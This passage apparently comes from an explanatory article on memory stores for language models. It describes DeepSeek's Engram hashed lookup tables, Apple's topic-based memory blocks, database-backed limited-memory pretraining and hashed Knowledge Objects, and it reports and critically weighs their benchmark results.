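*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a store of this kind built by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. At each position in a text, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens and turns each phrase into addresses in large tables of learned vectors. It uses a hash function, a fixed calculation that gives even very similar phrases unrelated addresses. Two phrases can get the same address by chance, so Engram calculates eight addresses for each phrase, each in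 a separate table.

The model then decides how much of the result to use. It multiplies the retrieved vector by

$$g = \sigma\!\left(\frac{h\cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $h$ is the model's internal state and $k$ is a vector computed from the table's entry, both rescaled to a standard length. $d$ is their number of dimensions, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the entry doesn't suit the context, $g$ should be close to zero.

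Cheng and colleagues' baseline was a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative MLPs ("experts") in each layer and uses only a few for each token. To build the Engram model, they removed 17 of the 72 selectable experts in each layer and gave the freed parameters to Engram. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion per token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order.

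| Test | Mainly measures | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Fact recall | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA | Fact recall | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH | Reasoning | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| RACE-High | Reading comprehension | 75.4 | 78.2 |

Reasoning improved more than fact recall. The gain on PopQA is too small to mean much, especially with one training run per model. If interference in shared weights caused most factual errors, the table would probably have helped recall much more.

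However, Engram looks up phrases rather than facts. An entry for "capital of France" could help the model produce "Paris", but in "France, whose capital is", the last three words don't include the country, so the rest of the network still has to connect France with its capital.

Cheng and colleagues think the table mainly saves layers. Earlier research found that a model needed about six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a particular person. With Engram, the model's internal states for names at layer 5 most resembled those at about layer 12 of the ordinary model. The model with Engram may therefore have more layers left for reasoning, which suggests that facts and reasoning could be competing for steps of computation as well as for storage.

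Another possibility is that Engram just makes a better model overall. To test this, Cheng and colleagues took a copy of the Engram model from slightly earlier in training, when its loss matched that of the finished ordinary model. After both had the same further training on long texts, the Engram model found 97.0% of the items in a task that asks for several details hidden in a long text, compared with 84.2% for the ordinary model. So at least one benefit was larger than the loss alone would suggest. However, the task tests how well a model uses its prompt, not reasoning or recall from the weights.

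A table can't replace the rest of the network. In smaller models with a fixed number of parameters, the loss was lowest when about 20–25% of the parameters not in use for a given token belonged to the table. At 60%, the model did only about as well as one with no table.

Cheng and colleagues also switched off the Engram table in the finished model, which then kept 29–44% of its score on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension. They conclude that the table is the main store of facts. That may be too strong, because the model had never trained without the table. If the model relied on it to recognise names, switching it off could prevent the model from retrieving facts stored in its other weights.

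### Weights for each topic

*Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, an Apple study by Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025), describes a model that stores knowledge in extra weights, which it loads according to topic. The researchers divided 3.2 billion web documents into 16 broad groups by the similarity of their embeddings, then split each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated the split twice more to make four levels. In the main experiments, each group in the first three levels had its own block of weights.

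For each question, the system finds the closest group at each level and adds the three matching blocks to the model's MLP layers. It selects blocks the same way during training, so a document about chemistry updates the main model and the blocks for its own topics but not the other blocks.

Pouransari and colleagues also trained a generic block, as large as the fetched blocks combined but the same for every question, to check that the benefit didn't come just from a larger model or more training. Their "specific knowledge" tests include trivia and science questions, and their "common knowledge" tests mostly cover reading comprehension and everyday understanding.

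| Main model | Specific knowledge, generic block | Specific knowledge, fetched blocks | Common knowledge, generic block | Common knowledge, fetched blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 35.7% | 40.3% | 47.9% | 48.7% |
| 410 million parameters | 41.8% | 45.9% | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| 1.4 billion parameters | 51.3% | 54.9% | 64.4% | 64.5% |

The fetched blocks helped almost entirely with specific knowledge, and they helped most with rare facts. For the roughly 24 chemical elements that the training text mentioned least, the largest model gave the right atomic number 17% of the time before it had a memory and 83% afterwards.

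The main model may have benefited from having less to store. With the generic block, the 410-million-parameter model scored 55.5% on common knowledge, compared with 53.2% for an ordinary model trained on the same total amount of text. However, the generic block adds about 12% more parameters, which may account for some of the gain. Pouransari and colleagues call the result preliminary and leave the effect on reasoning to future work.

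The models compared use the same number of weights at one time, but their total storage differs. The largest model's full set of blocks contains 21 billion parameters, 15 times as many as the model itself. Some of the improvement in recall is therefore to be expected from the extra space.

The grouping also puts similar material together. Each of the smallest groups in use contained nearly 800,000 documents on average, all on related subjects and all used to update the same block. On a simple version of the clustering view, this should store facts poorly. Pouransari and colleagues argue that it protects them, because forgetting comes from training on dissimilar text. The extra storage makes it hard to tell whether they are right. Grouping documents at random, with the same number of blocks, would be a better test.

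### Leaving facts out of the training loss

Both of these stores are still weights trained by next-token prediction. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes models that store facts in an ordinary database instead. Before pretraining, a smaller language model extracts facts about particular people, places and things from the training text and saves them in the database as triples of subject, relation and answer. The main model then learns to look facts up as it writes.

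During pretraining, answers from the database do not count towards the loss, so training does not reward the model for storing them in its weights. Models trained this way had lower perplexity on held-out text than models with standard pretraining, which suggests that learning facts normally takes up some of a model's training. But an answer from the database can also lower perplexity by making the words after it easier to predict, and lower perplexity alone does not show better reasoning.

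### Finding the right key

Zahn and colleagues propose a store called Knowledge Objects, in which facts don't interfere with each other. It saves each fact at an address that a hash function computes from the subject and the relation. Given "France" and "capital", it returns Paris, however many similar facts it contains. It was right every time in their tests, including one with 10,000 nearly identical wine measurements. When they changed 10 facts out of 100, the other 90 stayed correct, whereas the same changes to their additive matrix left only 1% of the others correct.

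This perfect score is unsurprising, because any working lookup table returns what it holds under a given key. But people ask questions in ordinary language, so Zahn and colleagues also tried turning each question into an embedding and searching for the closest stored fact. With 16,309 facts from Wikipedia, the closest one was correct only 45.7% of the time. The right fact was among the closest five 77.6% of the time and among the closest ten 87.8%, so a language model that read all ten might do considerably better.

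Storing each fact separately therefore keeps facts from damaging one another in storage, but similar facts still compete during the search. Accuracy also depended on the form of the facts, falling to 4.1% when the store held the original Wikipedia sentences instead of triples. The test questions came from templates, which probably made them unusually similar to the triples.

A language model could convert each question into an exact key, but it would need to use the same name for a relation every time. In Zahn and colleagues' labelling test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the expected name 70% of the time, GPT-5.2 60%, and GPT-4o-mini 50%. If a model had a 70% chance of choosing the expected name when storing a fact, and independently the same chance when looking it up, it would be right both times only 49% of the time. A fixed list of relations would help, but the model would still have to choose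 the right one.

Making that choice is a form of generalisation. "What's the French capital?" and "Name the city that is France's seat of government" should lead to the same key, although they share few words. "What is France's largest city?" needs a different key, even though the answer is also Paris. A hash function can't choose keys this way, because any change in wording produces a different key.

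Engram has a small version of the same problem. Before it computes an address, it merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, which reduces the vocabulary by 23%. "Apple" and "apple" become the same token. This helps when a sentence about fruit begins with the word, but the rest of the network has to infer from context whether the text is about the company.
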